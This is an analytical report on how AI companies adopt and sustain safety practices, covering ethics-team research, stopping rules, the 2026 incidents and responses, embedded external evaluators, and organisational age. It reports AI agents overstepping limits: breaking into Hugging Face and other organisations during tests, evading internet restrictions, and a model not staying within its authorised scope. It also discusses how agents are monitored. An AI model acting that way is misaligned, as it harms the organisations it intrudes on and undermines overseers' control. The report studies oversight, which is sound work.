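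Without a formal process, employees who raised problems did so at their own risk. Promotions depended on launches and targets, so an employee who delayed a product could damage their own career and other people's. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to find a serious problem just before a launch and have to report it without any protection. Several people said the pressure was worse for staff from marginalised groups, who often felt the strongest duty to speak up. If the people who care most about a practice are also the most likely to leave, their commitment alone will not sustain it.

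Almost all of this evidence comes from ethics staff, who naturally notice their own lack of power. A director at a large technology company, however, told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult its fairness team and that problems rarely arose, although academics had repeatedly criticised the company's algorithms for racial bias. The researchers also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of an AI ethics team at their company. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that ethics staff may have had even less reach than they thought.

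### Why tools spread more easily than release procedures

A few people in the studies worked at companies with more settled practices. Ahlawat and colleagues found that these practices, which included software tools that many teams used and set procedures for releasing a product, had become established in different ways.

The ethics team usually built a tool for a single product first, such as a measure of whether a model worked equally well for different groups of users. If the measure proved useful, the team added it to software that the whole company shared. One example was the platform for A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product by giving them to different users. Engineers then saw the fairness figure next to the business figures whenever they ran a test, and nobody had to remind them to check it.

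Ethics teams often had their own engineers, and the tool fitted into systems that product teams already used, so the two teams could agree to adopt it with little involvement from leaders. But a release procedure must apply even to teams that don't want it, and several departments and layers of management have to accept it. Ahlawat and colleagues concluded that such procedures can usually become standard only when leaders mandate them.

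If a company's 40 product teams all used one testing platform, a single agreement with the people who run it would be enough to show every team the fairness figure. An optional review before release would need a separate agreement with each team, and the teams in the greatest hurry would be the most likely to refuse. The review could cover 35 teams and still miss most of the releases that needed it.

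Some release procedures started as optional. At one company, ethics staff spent the optional period "banging on virtual doors" to get product teams to take part in ethics reviews, which later became compulsory with the support of senior leaders. The optional period gave ethics staff time to learn how to run the process and product teams time to get used to it. Companies also added the ethics review to the privacy, security and accessibility checks that product teams already expected. Ethics staff thus built participation before they had a mandate, much as Microsoft's security staff did before Bill Gates's memo gave them authority.

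Tools also spread easily because measuring a problem rarely interfered with a product team's other goals, whereas fixing it often did. One interviewee said of the fairness figure in the testing platform that "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another". Hannan and Freeman's theory predicts this pattern, since a new measurement doesn't change who has authority.

Even a compulsory release procedure did not always take the final decision away from the product team. At a company with well-defined procedures, managers brought in an ethics scientist three months before a major launch and told the scientist, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." The product team normally made the final decision, and many of the ethics staff thought it should. They saw their job as supplying information, and some felt they did not know enough about the product to weigh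 its benefits against its risks.

Legal requirements carried more weight. One person said that if a single lawyer said a regulation required a step, no amount of disagreement among executives could override it. But legal requirements also narrowed the work. One team stopped helping users understand how the company's systems worked and moved to legal compliance. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", because companies acted mainly on issues that could lead to legal trouble, a worse product or a public scandal.

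They also suggest checking whether a tool affects decisions by counting how often managers approve product updates that exceed the limit on a measure. If 50 updates exceeded the limit in a year and managers approved 45, the tool would rarely be stopping updates, even if every team used it. Companies could also count how often they approve updates that failed safety tests, which would be much better evidence of embedding than the number of tests they ran.

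### Accepting a stopping rule before it is needed

In *“Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment” is organizationally hard* (2023), Raymond Arnold, who works on the online forum LessWrong, discusses plans for developing very powerful AI by raising models' abilities step by step and using weaker AI to help make stronger AI safe. If the next step looks too dangerous, the company has to pause for as long as necessary. Arnold argues that employees must understand and accept the plan for pausing before anyone needs to use it.

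Arnold points to the practical problems an indefinite pause would cause. If the chief executive announces one, the researchers will soon have nothing to do, and managers will have to find them other work just when the managers need time to think about the danger. Left to themselves, the researchers may go on making the models more capable. People who don't know what the pause means for their jobs will press managers to end it, and people who disagree with it can take their knowledge to a rival. Staff who never believed in the danger will also have been looking for ways around the tests. Arnold therefore puts more weight on culture than on written procedures, and thinks AI companies should make culture one of their top three priorities.

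Arnold admits that he may not persuade readers of that ranking, which rests largely on his own experience of trying to change organisations. His only figure for how long such change takes comes from an Iowa hospital group that claimed to have greatly reduced serious safety events over eight years. He did not know how the group defined these events and was unsure whether to believe the claim, so eight years is not a usable estimate for AI companies.

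The interviews partly support him. The optional period before a compulsory review gave staff the kind of advance notice he recommends. At some companies, product teams that resented the ethics staff decided ethical questions without consulting them, much as he would expect. But most product teams in the study by Ali and colleagues accepted the aims of the ethics staff and still found no time for them before a launch. General agreement with a stopping rule is therefore not enough. Staff would also need to know who decides, what they will work on during the pause and whether anyone will hold the missed targets against them.

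Arnold's argument is mainly about the people whose work would stop, but the people who run the tests may be reluctant too. If they believe that release decisions belong to the product team, they may never clearly ask for a stop. Legal requirements partly contradict his view, because lawyers could get product teams to do things the teams had not accepted. Still, making someone complete a document is easier than keeping researchers from working on the same idea elsewhere.

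### Routine and visible danger

The policy researcher David Manheim also thinks that safety depends on culture, because audits and standards become box-ticking when staff don't care about their purpose. He doubts that AI companies can build such a culture in the usual way. In other dangerous industries, people learn to take safety seriously by repeating checklists and drills for current hazards and by being personally exposed to the risks. Most of the AI risks that concern Manheim are rare, lie in the future and would mainly harm people outside the company. Staff also disagree about how serious these risks are. Manheim suggests that companies could partly make up for this with audits, systematic efforts to identify future risks, and red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its faults.

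The interviews support the claim that visible danger matters. Product leaders often thought the harms raised by ethics staff were hypothetical, and nobody could easily show what harm a product change had prevented. Ethics staff gained much more control during elections, public unrest and scandals, when the company could see the consequences of a mistake. That control was temporary, but some of the work lasted. For example, one engineer's emergency method for distinguishing kinds of sensitive content led to a broader project.

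Visible danger does not guarantee care, however. Someone who had worked in a biological laboratory told Arnold that, although the hazards were familiar and the rules strict, workers generally put in as little safety effort as they could get away with, and managers argued for the lowest safety category they could justify.

Manheim's point about repetition applies less well to the ethics teams. Engineers using a shared testing platform saw a fairness figure with every test, so they repeated the check routinely without waiting for an accident. AI companies can therefore create safety routines where a check is cheap and products change often. Tests for dangerous abilities are harder to repeat because they are expensive and a company releases few large models a year, though it could get more practice by testing smaller or unfinished ones. Engineers also have to act on the results, because if they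 see a poor fairness figure every week and release the product anyway, they mostly learn to ignore it.

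## What changed inside AI companies after the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

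Earlier interviews with ethics staff suggested that safety work gains influence during a scandal and loses some of it afterwards. The second half of 2026 tested this on a much larger scale. The companies and the press dated most of what happened, and those dates show which changes came quickly.

### Pauses, restarts and new requirements

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work that summer. Several of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. OpenAI described its measures in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), *Research acceleration* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*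 (2026) and Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) report two later steps by OpenAI.

| Date in 2026 | Company | Step | What followed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 20 July | OpenAI | Suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks, which had failed in ways that earlier tests missed | Access returned after new tests and closer monitoring | OpenAI |
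| 20 July | OpenAI | Shut down a computing service used for training, and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The service returned with restrictions, and the pause lasted two weeks | OpenAI |
| 7 August | OpenAI | Confined its Astra model to higher-security research environments | Researchers shifted computing power to other models | OpenAI |
| 28 August | OpenAI | Restarted its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which had been on hold | Release of GPT-6 Astra began on 3 September, with limits on its cyber abilities | OpenAI |
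| By 31 August | Anthropic | Halted external cyber evaluations and paused riskier reinforcement learning | The training pause lasted several weeks | Anthropic |
| 20 to 25 September | OpenAI | Paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | No fixed end date | Press Trust of India |
| 28 September (reported) | OpenAI | Shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | A later version appeared in OpenAI's published data | Reuters |

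OpenAI shut down the training service as soon as it discovered what its agents had done, about a week after the break-in. An emergency stop can be this fast because it needs only one order from someone senior. Outsiders may learn little from such an order, as the September pause shows. The Press Trust of India traced the pause to an agent that had evaded internet restrictions on 20 September, while the Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026), linked it to incidents during the summer. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, but only OpenAI can judge whether it has met that condition.

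New requirements are closer to being embedded practices than pauses are, because they are meant to outlast the emergency. OpenAI said it had raised its safety standards and now required stronger evidence of acceptable behaviour throughout training. In effect, models must pass evaluations during development as well as before release. The company hasn't published test records showing how often training runs have met the new standard or been stopped for failing it.

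The restrictions of 7 August are better evidence that an existing rule worked. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already required safeguards during development for a model at the "Critical" level, and the company acted on preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity. However, OpenAI had discovered its agents' break-in less than three weeks earlier, so ignoring the rule would have been unusually hard to defend.

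### Where the computing power went

OpenAI also reported that in the week after it restricted Astra, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of the decline.

These percentages imply that, in the work OpenAI analysed, other models had been using nearly three times as much computing power as Astra. If Astra began with 100 units and the others with roughly 293, Astra lost about 59 and the others gained about 50. The total therefore fell by about 2 per cent, from 393 units to 384. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* says the computing power "moved rather than stopped".

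Raymond Arnold worried that researchers with nothing to do during a pause would press managers to end it. Most of OpenAI's affected researchers seem to have had other models to work on, which could make restrictions easier to sustain. But it may also mean that restricting one model does little to slow a company's research as a whole. A restriction can contain a danger specific to that model, but if the danger comes from how the company trains all its models, it remains in the work on the others.

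### The release that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because of the results of its internal tests. The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. In a hypothetical case of this problem, an agent asked to repair one program might also change another that the user had told it to leave alone.

OpenAI decided not to release a planned model, giving up a launch date and whatever revenue the model would have earned. Most evidence about AI companies' safety practices does not involve a withheld product. An organisation that ran tests only for appearances could simply have published the results and released the model anyway.

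But the decision came within days of OpenAI pausing much of its other work on advanced models, and after a summer of bad publicity. Another incident involving a newly released model could have hurt the company more than the delay. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the model failed a written threshold or executives made a one-off judgement. The decision therefore does not show that the gate would work when executives are not already alarmed, as it would have to if it were embedded.

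Later models will be a better test. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* discusses data that OpenAI released in late November, which included GPT-6.2. If OpenAI held that version to the same standard after the immediate alarm had passed, this would be stronger evidence than the first refusal. Loosening the standard could also be legitimate, but the company would need to explain what it had learned since September.

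### More staff time for safety

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November follow-up to its September post of the same name, reports that documented workweeks on safety and alignment rose by 77 per cent between January and September. Alignment means making models behave as their developers intend. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, this rise was the largest in absolute terms among OpenAI's research categories, and OpenAI attributed it to both hiring and existing employees turning to safety work.

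Reassigning staff and hiring more is a bigger commitment than publishing a policy, so the increase matters even though OpenAI reported it itself. But the period starts in January, six months before the Hugging Face incident, so the figure doesn't show how much of the increase the incident caused. Some of the increase may also reflect better record-keeping, particularly if employees became more likely to label their work as safety after July.

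The share of effort devoted to safety may have grown less than the total amount of safety work. If a company records 100 weeks of safety work in January and 177 in September, while its research staff grows by half, safety work per researcher rises by only 18 per cent. A count of weeks also does not show whether the additional staff can stop anything.

The amount of work that needs supervision is growing too. The 77 per cent increase over eight months averages about 7 per cent a month. TechRadar reports that the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on AI coding agents rose about 60 per cent between September and October, from $1,500 to $2,400. Spending is a crude measure of risk, and a single month may be unusual. But Hannan and Freeman argued that inertia is relative, so a company can expand its safety work quickly and still fall behind.

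### From a pledge to four agreements

Pauses and staffing are internal decisions, and outsiders mostly have to rely on the company's account of them. Embedded evaluators could change that, because they work inside an AI company with access to its internal models, records and staff. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo added that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model. An outsider who receives only the final model cannot check whether the company's monitoring covered every agent its staff were running.

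Companies had already tried giving outside evaluators more access before the summer. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating developers let METR examine their most capable internal models and gave it private information about how they used and monitored AI. Each developer approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

From 21 July to 11 August, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research each placed one researcher inside OpenAI to examine its system for monitoring agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two researchers could see internal code and speak to some technical staff. They worked under escort, on devices that stayed in the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not independently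 reveal what OpenAI had redacted.

On 12 September, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators as the first step towards slowing the development of advanced AI. He committed Anthropic to the step whether or not its rivals followed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same day to match it and promised evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft soon endorsed the idea.

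Six days after Amodei's pledge, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked for five things:

- evaluators who are independent of the company, control their own reports and receive no payment that depends on their findings
- several evaluating organisations with different expertise, free to disclose where they disagree
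- publication of methods, findings and terms, with redactions limited in time and purpose, and direct access to the company's board
- protection against retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding
- access equivalent to that of the company's own highly privileged employees, including private conversations with relevant staff

Some of the signatories worked for organisations that stood to gain such access, but most of the conditions are ordinary requirements for an independent audit. Three days later, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommended that assessments be continuous and that evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly. It also recommended clear procedures for taking disputes to someone more senior.

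On 29 September President Trump and six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to strengthen internal controls, use an external auditor and give a board committee responsibility for safety. Like the Seoul commitments, the accord is a public promise organised by a government and has no legal force. The Associated Press described it as self-policing in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord gave OpenAI a second reason to bring in outsiders.

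On 16 November, 65 days after Altman's pledge, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce is a non-profit research laboratory, and Goodfire specialises in studying what happens inside AI models. Transluce's staff were due to start in early December, at least 80 days after the pledge.

OpenAI copied the promise within a day, and the other companies' leaders endorsed the idea within about a week. But turning OpenAI's promise into contracts took more than two months, because people had to agree on what the evaluators could see, whom they could question and what they could publish.

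### What OpenAI promised and what it granted

The assessors have different tasks and terms. The main published details come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the passages of OpenAI's announcement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Assessor | Main question | Scope | Publication |
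|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models covertly work against their developers, and would anyone notice? | Six people for four months | Two reports, with possible redactions of confidential evidence |
| METR | Did OpenAI miss dangerous behaviour in its largest reinforcement learning run? | One training run, with a second assessment of monitoring still under negotiation | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
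| Transluce | Do OpenAI's own tests catch behaviour such as deception? | Six weeks and a handful of models | A report on released models only, with possible redactions |
| Goodfire | What do models' internal workings reveal during training? | Researchers embedded with OpenAI's teams | Some findings, though the main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

The contract gives Transluce less access than was promised, and no one seriously disputes this. Transluce states that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Its staff can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, read models' unedited reasoning and review selected safety tests. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

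Apollo and OpenAI agree on which models, periods and questions Apollo's access covers, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may speak only to employees OpenAI has approved.

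According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report, assessors contacted by an employee who is not on the approved list must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Such an employee therefore could not report a problem to them without the company finding out. Apollo also cannot publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

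The right to publish also falls short of the evaluators' minimum conditions. Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI has not released, which is an important restriction because the case for embedding evaluators rests largely on what models do before release. Transluce will give its unredacted findings, including those about unreleased models, to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

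The terms were still better than those of the summer. In their earlier pilot, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose redactions. Apollo and Transluce can explain how redactions affected their conclusions, and Transluce also promises to publish which access requests OpenAI approved or declined.

The amount of work has also grown. Two researchers working for three weeks put in six person-weeks, while six Apollo staff working full time for four months would put in about 104, roughly 17 times as many. More time inside the company doesn't guarantee reviewers access to the right records, but it makes them less likely to miss a problem because they ran out of time.

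The pilots do not match GovAI's proposal for continuous assessment. A team that works at OpenAI for six weeks can learn how the company tests models during those weeks, but staff may be more careful while the visitors are there. An assessor who stays for years, or returns without much notice, would have a better chance of seeing how staff normally work.

### The dispute over the pilots

OpenAI argues that a scoped pilot is a reasonable place to start because embedded assessment is new and has no established standards. In its announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, it says that assessors will get some of the same resources as its own researchers, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. Assessors may also ask to interview employees who are not yet on the approved list. OpenAI told NPR that it expected to deepen the relationships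 over time.

There are good reasons to limit access at first. Evaluators who move to a rival could take valuable technical knowledge with them, and CNA reports that AI companies worry about this. Access to training systems is also a security risk, especially at a company that has just had a serious security failure. And METR may learn more by examining one training run thoroughly than by looking briefly at everything OpenAI does.

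Critics accept much of this but object that Altman promised something else. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI approves the assessors' team members in many cases and can choose which staff the assessors interview. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the main restrictions the article describes also appear in statements by the assessors or OpenAI.

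Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, takes a position between the two. He welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them, but says the pilots do not fulfil Altman's pledge. He also points out that OpenAI presented the pilots as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention the pledge. If the accord becomes the standard, OpenAI could claim to have kept its word without ever giving evaluators the same access as an employee.

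The objection about independence applies most strongly to Goodfire. Its main task is to help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems, which could make models safer but is closer to consulting than to auditing. Mowshowitz also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Transluce, by contrast, accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers computing and equipment costs.

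The evaluators' conduct suggests that they have limited bargaining power. Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed the minimum conditions in a personal capacity on 18 September. Eight weeks later Transluce announced an agreement that did not meet the fifth condition. It may have judged that limited access was more useful than none, and its decision to publish the restrictions supports that reading. But companies have less reason to offer better terms if evaluators accept less than their stated minimum.

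Full access would not solve a more basic problem. Apollo Research warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that the assessments may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions. Transluce can take a disagreement over its terms to OpenAI's executives and the board's safety committee, but nothing in its published terms lets it delay a release. The ethics staff in the earlier interviews were often in the same position.

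### Other developers

OpenAI's agreements do not bind its competitors. Anthropic made the original pledge, but on 18 November NPR still described its programme as one the company had said it would set up. Google, Meta and xAI signed the White House accord, and the heads of xAI and Google DeepMind had endorsed embedded evaluators. An endorsement does not settle who will do the assessing, when they will start or what they may see. OpenAI took two months to settle those questions.

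Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied in September that the industry did not need a general slowdown. As evidence, he cited Meta's delay of its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The delay suggests that Meta also has some process that can hold back a model, but a company's account of its own decision cannot replace an outside assessment.

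OpenAI has tried to start another practice that other developers could copy. In late November it published measurements of how well its models had learned to predict text in the first stage of training, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers use the measure to compare progress and set shared safety standards. He acknowledged that the figures would help competitors judge OpenAI's position. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who had signed the evaluators' conditions, thanked the company and said it had shared more than Anthropic had. No law requires developers to publish these measurements, so whether any competitor does so will be a fairly good test of whether companies copy each other's practices voluntarily.

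### A lawsuit and three dismissals

California sued OpenAI the same week the company announced the pilots, according to ITPro. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". He also accused OpenAI of having a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety and accountability.

These are allegations, and the number of incidents depends heavily on what California counts as one. But if the case proceeds far enough, the court could require OpenAI to produce internal messages, test results and records of disputed decisions. These could show whether its safety rules governed its work before July.

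OpenAI dismissed three employees who had worked on safety. NPR reports that they later said they feared the company was retreating from its promise on embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that embedded auditing would achieve its aims only if auditors had genuine employee-level access, and called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly.

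NPR's report does not give OpenAI's reasons for the dismissals, and the employees' later criticism does not establish that the company dismissed them for their views. Their departure still matters because outside evaluators depend on someone inside the company who knows where records are and which engineer to ask. During the Hugging Face investigation, the outside researchers had only six days on site, so a contact who could save them a day of searching was valuable. An embedded programme would survive losing such a person because others would have the same knowledge and authority.

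### Early speed and later persistence

The events since July show that AI companies can stop training within a day, restrict a model within weeks and negotiate access for outsiders within months. Journalists, officials and employees were paying close attention at every step, so these events cannot show whether OpenAI or Anthropic would have acted as quickly without a scandal.

The period is also too short to measure whether practices last. A practice that began in August has not had time to go through a change of leadership or several years without an accident. INPO was founded quickly but took years to gain real force, drug companies' caution after a serious error faded, and AI companies weakened many commitments in their own safety frameworks at the next revision.

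Apollo's reports should show fairly soon whether OpenAI withheld evidence, and Transluce's should list the requests that OpenAI refused. If the refusals mostly concern trade secrets, OpenAI's case for a cautious start will look stronger, but if they mostly concern unreleased models or embarrassing incidents, critics will have better evidence than the wording of a contract. Transluce and OpenAI also intend to carry out a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027. Infobae reports that in 2027 Transluce plans to examine how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether a model is ready for release.

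## Whether young firms embed safety practices faster than established ones

OpenAI, founded in 2015, quickly shut down a training service in July 2026, as Hannan and Freeman's theory would predict for such a young company. Stinchcombe's liability of newness suggests that a young company may have more trouble turning a quick decision into a routine. Research on organisational age mostly concerns other kinds of change, but it gives some reason to think that a young firm's speed depends heavily on what its founders wanted.

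### Founders and later bureaucracy in Silicon Valley

The best evidence on founders comes from the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies, which Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001) describe in *Labor Pains*. In 1994 and 1995, researchers visited young Silicon Valley firms in computing, telecommunications, semiconductors and medical technology. The sample of 173 included only firms with at least ten employees, and nearly all were ten years old or less.

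The researchers asked a founder of each firm whether he or she had started with "an organizational model or blueprint in mind". They classified the answers by what would keep employees at the firm, how the firm would choose them and how it would control their work. These choices allow 36 combinations, but about 70 per cent of the answers matched or came close to one of five models.

| Founder's model | Why employees stay | What the firm hires for | What controls the work | Share of founders |
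|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Interesting work | Skills for a particular task | Colleagues and company culture | 34% |
| Commitment | Attachment to the firm | Fit with its values | Colleagues and company culture | 13% |
| Star | Interesting work | Long-term potential | Professional standards | 11% |
| Autocracy | Pay | Skills for a particular task | The boss, in person | 7% |
| Bureaucracy | Interesting work or a chance to develop | Skills for a particular role | Written procedures | 6% |

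The engineering share is probably too high, because the researchers chose that model's options whenever an answer was unclear.

In *Building the iron cage* (1999), the same team found that firms whose founders had a bureaucratic model later had more management and administration than otherwise similar firms, especially firms whose founders had a commitment model. The founder's model also predicted the amount of administration in the mid-1990s, but the current chief executive's model did not. This makes it less likely that founders had simply revised their memories to match how their firms turned out.

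Of the 50 firms that began with the engineering model, 12 had moved to bureaucracy by the time of the interviews, but none of the 21 that began with the commitment model had done so. Engineers in a bureaucratic start-up would find an evaluation gate familiar, while those in a company that runs on trust between colleagues might take it as a sign of distrust.

One founder who ran her firm on a bureaucratic model had worked at a large technology company. Her first task as chief executive was to write an employee handbook, and she set up systems suited to a far larger firm, including some that nobody had fully used yet. Employees seldom left. Although bureaucracy is unpopular in Silicon Valley, firms that kept any other model from the start did not have significantly lower turnover than firms that kept a bureaucratic one. A young AI company could similarly set up a release procedure before it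 has an AI system dangerous enough to need one.

### The cost of changing the founders' model

Introducing formal procedures later was harder. Baron and colleagues had usable data on employee turnover from 101 firms, which lost an average of 13 per cent of their staff a year. In the simplest version of their analysis, the square root of a firm's turnover rate was 2.594 plus 0.660 for each part of the model that had changed. Squaring the result gives a turnover rate of 6.7 per cent with no changes and 20.9 per cent with all three parts changed, a gap of about 14 percentage points. Baron and colleagues report a gap of only 3.92 points because they squared the difference between the two roots instead of squaring each root and then subtracting.

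Differences of this size soon change who works at a firm. At 13 per cent annual turnover, 57 per cent of an original group of employees remain after four years. At 26 per cent, fewer than 30 per cent do. Firms that had changed their model also had fewer employees with five or more years' service and more who had joined in the past six months, even after the researchers allowed for recent turnover. The longest-serving people seem to have been the most likely to leave. A company that reorganised to make its safety rules stricter could therefore lose the testers who knew how to apply them.

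The researchers could not determine when firms changed their models, so high turnover may sometimes have come first and prompted the change. Replacing the chief executive had little association with turnover once they accounted for changes to the model. Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006), in *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*, followed the firms until June 2001 and found that hiring an outsider as chief executive did not appreciably raise the risk of failure, whereas changing the founders' model did. If this carries over to safety practices, changing the leader threatens a gate less than changing the terms on which people work.

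The Stanford project includes no established firms, so it cannot show whether start-ups in general accept formal rules sooner than older companies do. It can only explain why some start-ups accept them sooner than others.

### What changes as organisations age

*Resetting the Clock* (Amburgey, Kelly and Barnett, 1993) compares organisations of different ages, using the histories of more than a thousand Finnish newspapers over almost two centuries. Changes such as a new publication schedule raised a newspaper's risk of closing, and the added risk faded with time. The added risk was greater for older newspapers, which had more established routines to disrupt.

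The newspaper study also found that a newspaper that had just made one kind of change became more likely to make the same kind again, until that effect faded too. Anthropic's safety policy has followed a similar pattern: the company revised it four more times in the five months after rewriting it in February 2026. An organisation that has learned how to change a rule finds the next change easier, which makes it easier to update a safety gate for new dangers but also to loosen it.

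*Aging, Obsolescence, and Organizational Innovation*, by Jesper Sørensen and Toby Stuart (2000), found that older semiconductor and biotechnology firms obtained patents at a higher rate than younger ones. But the older firms' inventions drew more on their own earlier work and on older technology, so the firms fell behind the newest developments. By analogy, an established AI company might run a familiar security test efficiently but be slow to notice that its models have acquired an ability the test doesn't cover. The analogy is limited because patents measure invention, and an inventive company may still fail to follow its own safety rules.

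In *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), a book mainly about government agencies, Anthony Downs explained more fully why organisations gain rules as they age. Many agencies begin as a small group of enthusiasts with one goal and few procedures. As similar cases recur, officials write down what worked. These rules save time and make decisions more consistent, but they also multiply. Officials begin to judge one another by whether they followed the rules and pay less attention to the original purpose. People who have mastered the procedures then have a reason to defend them.

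In Downs's account, a growing bureau creates promotions, which attract ambitious people who propose new activities to rise. Once growth slows, some of them leave for faster-growing organisations and others stay to protect their positions. Downs concluded that organisations become more conservative with age unless they grow very quickly or replace many of their staff.

He based this on observation and reasoning about officials' motives, without a statistical test. His theory is still useful because it distinguishes installing a gate from keeping it. An old bureau would resist the gate at first, then defend it along with every other rule, possibly even after the tests had stopped measuring anything dangerous.

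### Twelve AI developers by age

The twelve companies with published safety frameworks range from Microsoft, founded in 1975, to xAI, founded in 2023. The table lists them by age. The framework dates, version counts and explanations come from Zhu, and the scores come from Stelling and colleagues, who assessed the frameworks in force in 2025.

| Developer | Founded | First framework | Versions | How the developer explained revisions | Score |
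|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1975 | February 2025 | 2 | Changelog | 18% |
| Nvidia | 1993 | February 2025 | 1 | No revision | 16% |
| Amazon | 1994 | February 2025 | 1 | No revision | 18% |
| Naver | 1999 | June 2024 | 2 | Prose account | 10% |
| Meta | 2004 | February 2025 | 2 | Changelog | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 2010 (Google in 1998) | May 2024 | 4 | Two announcements, one changelog | 20% |
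| OpenAI | 2015 | December 2023 | 2 | Changelog | 33% |
| G42 | 2018 | February 2025 | 1 | No revision | 24% |
| Cohere | 2019 | February 2025 | 1 | No revision | 8% |
| Anthropic | 2021 | September 2023 | 9 | Marked-up copies for five of eight revisions, changelogs or an announcement for the rest | 34% |
| Magic | 2022 | July 2024 | 1 | No revision | 11% |
| xAI | 2023 | February 2025 | 5, including two drafts | No account | 16% |

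The highest and lowest scores both belong to young companies. The six companies founded in 2015 or later average 21 per cent, and the six older ones average 17. The younger group's scores span 26 percentage points, compared with 11 for the older group. Across all twelve, the rank correlation between founding year and score is almost exactly zero, whether Google DeepMind is dated from 2010 or from Google's founding.

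The first two companies to publish a safety framework were young, but so were two of the last three. Measuring how long each company existed before it adopted a framework would be misleading, because the idea dates only from 2023, when Microsoft was already 48 years old.

The table also leaves out the six signatories of the Seoul commitments that METR listed as having no framework, all founded in 2019 or later. Half of the twelve young signatories had therefore published no framework, while six of the eight older ones had published one and the other two, IBM and Samsung, had published something narrower. Looking only at the twelve frameworks makes young companies seem better than the full list justifies. Youth may not explain the gap, since three of the six companies without a framework are Chinese and some of the six may not have thought their models powerful enough to need one.

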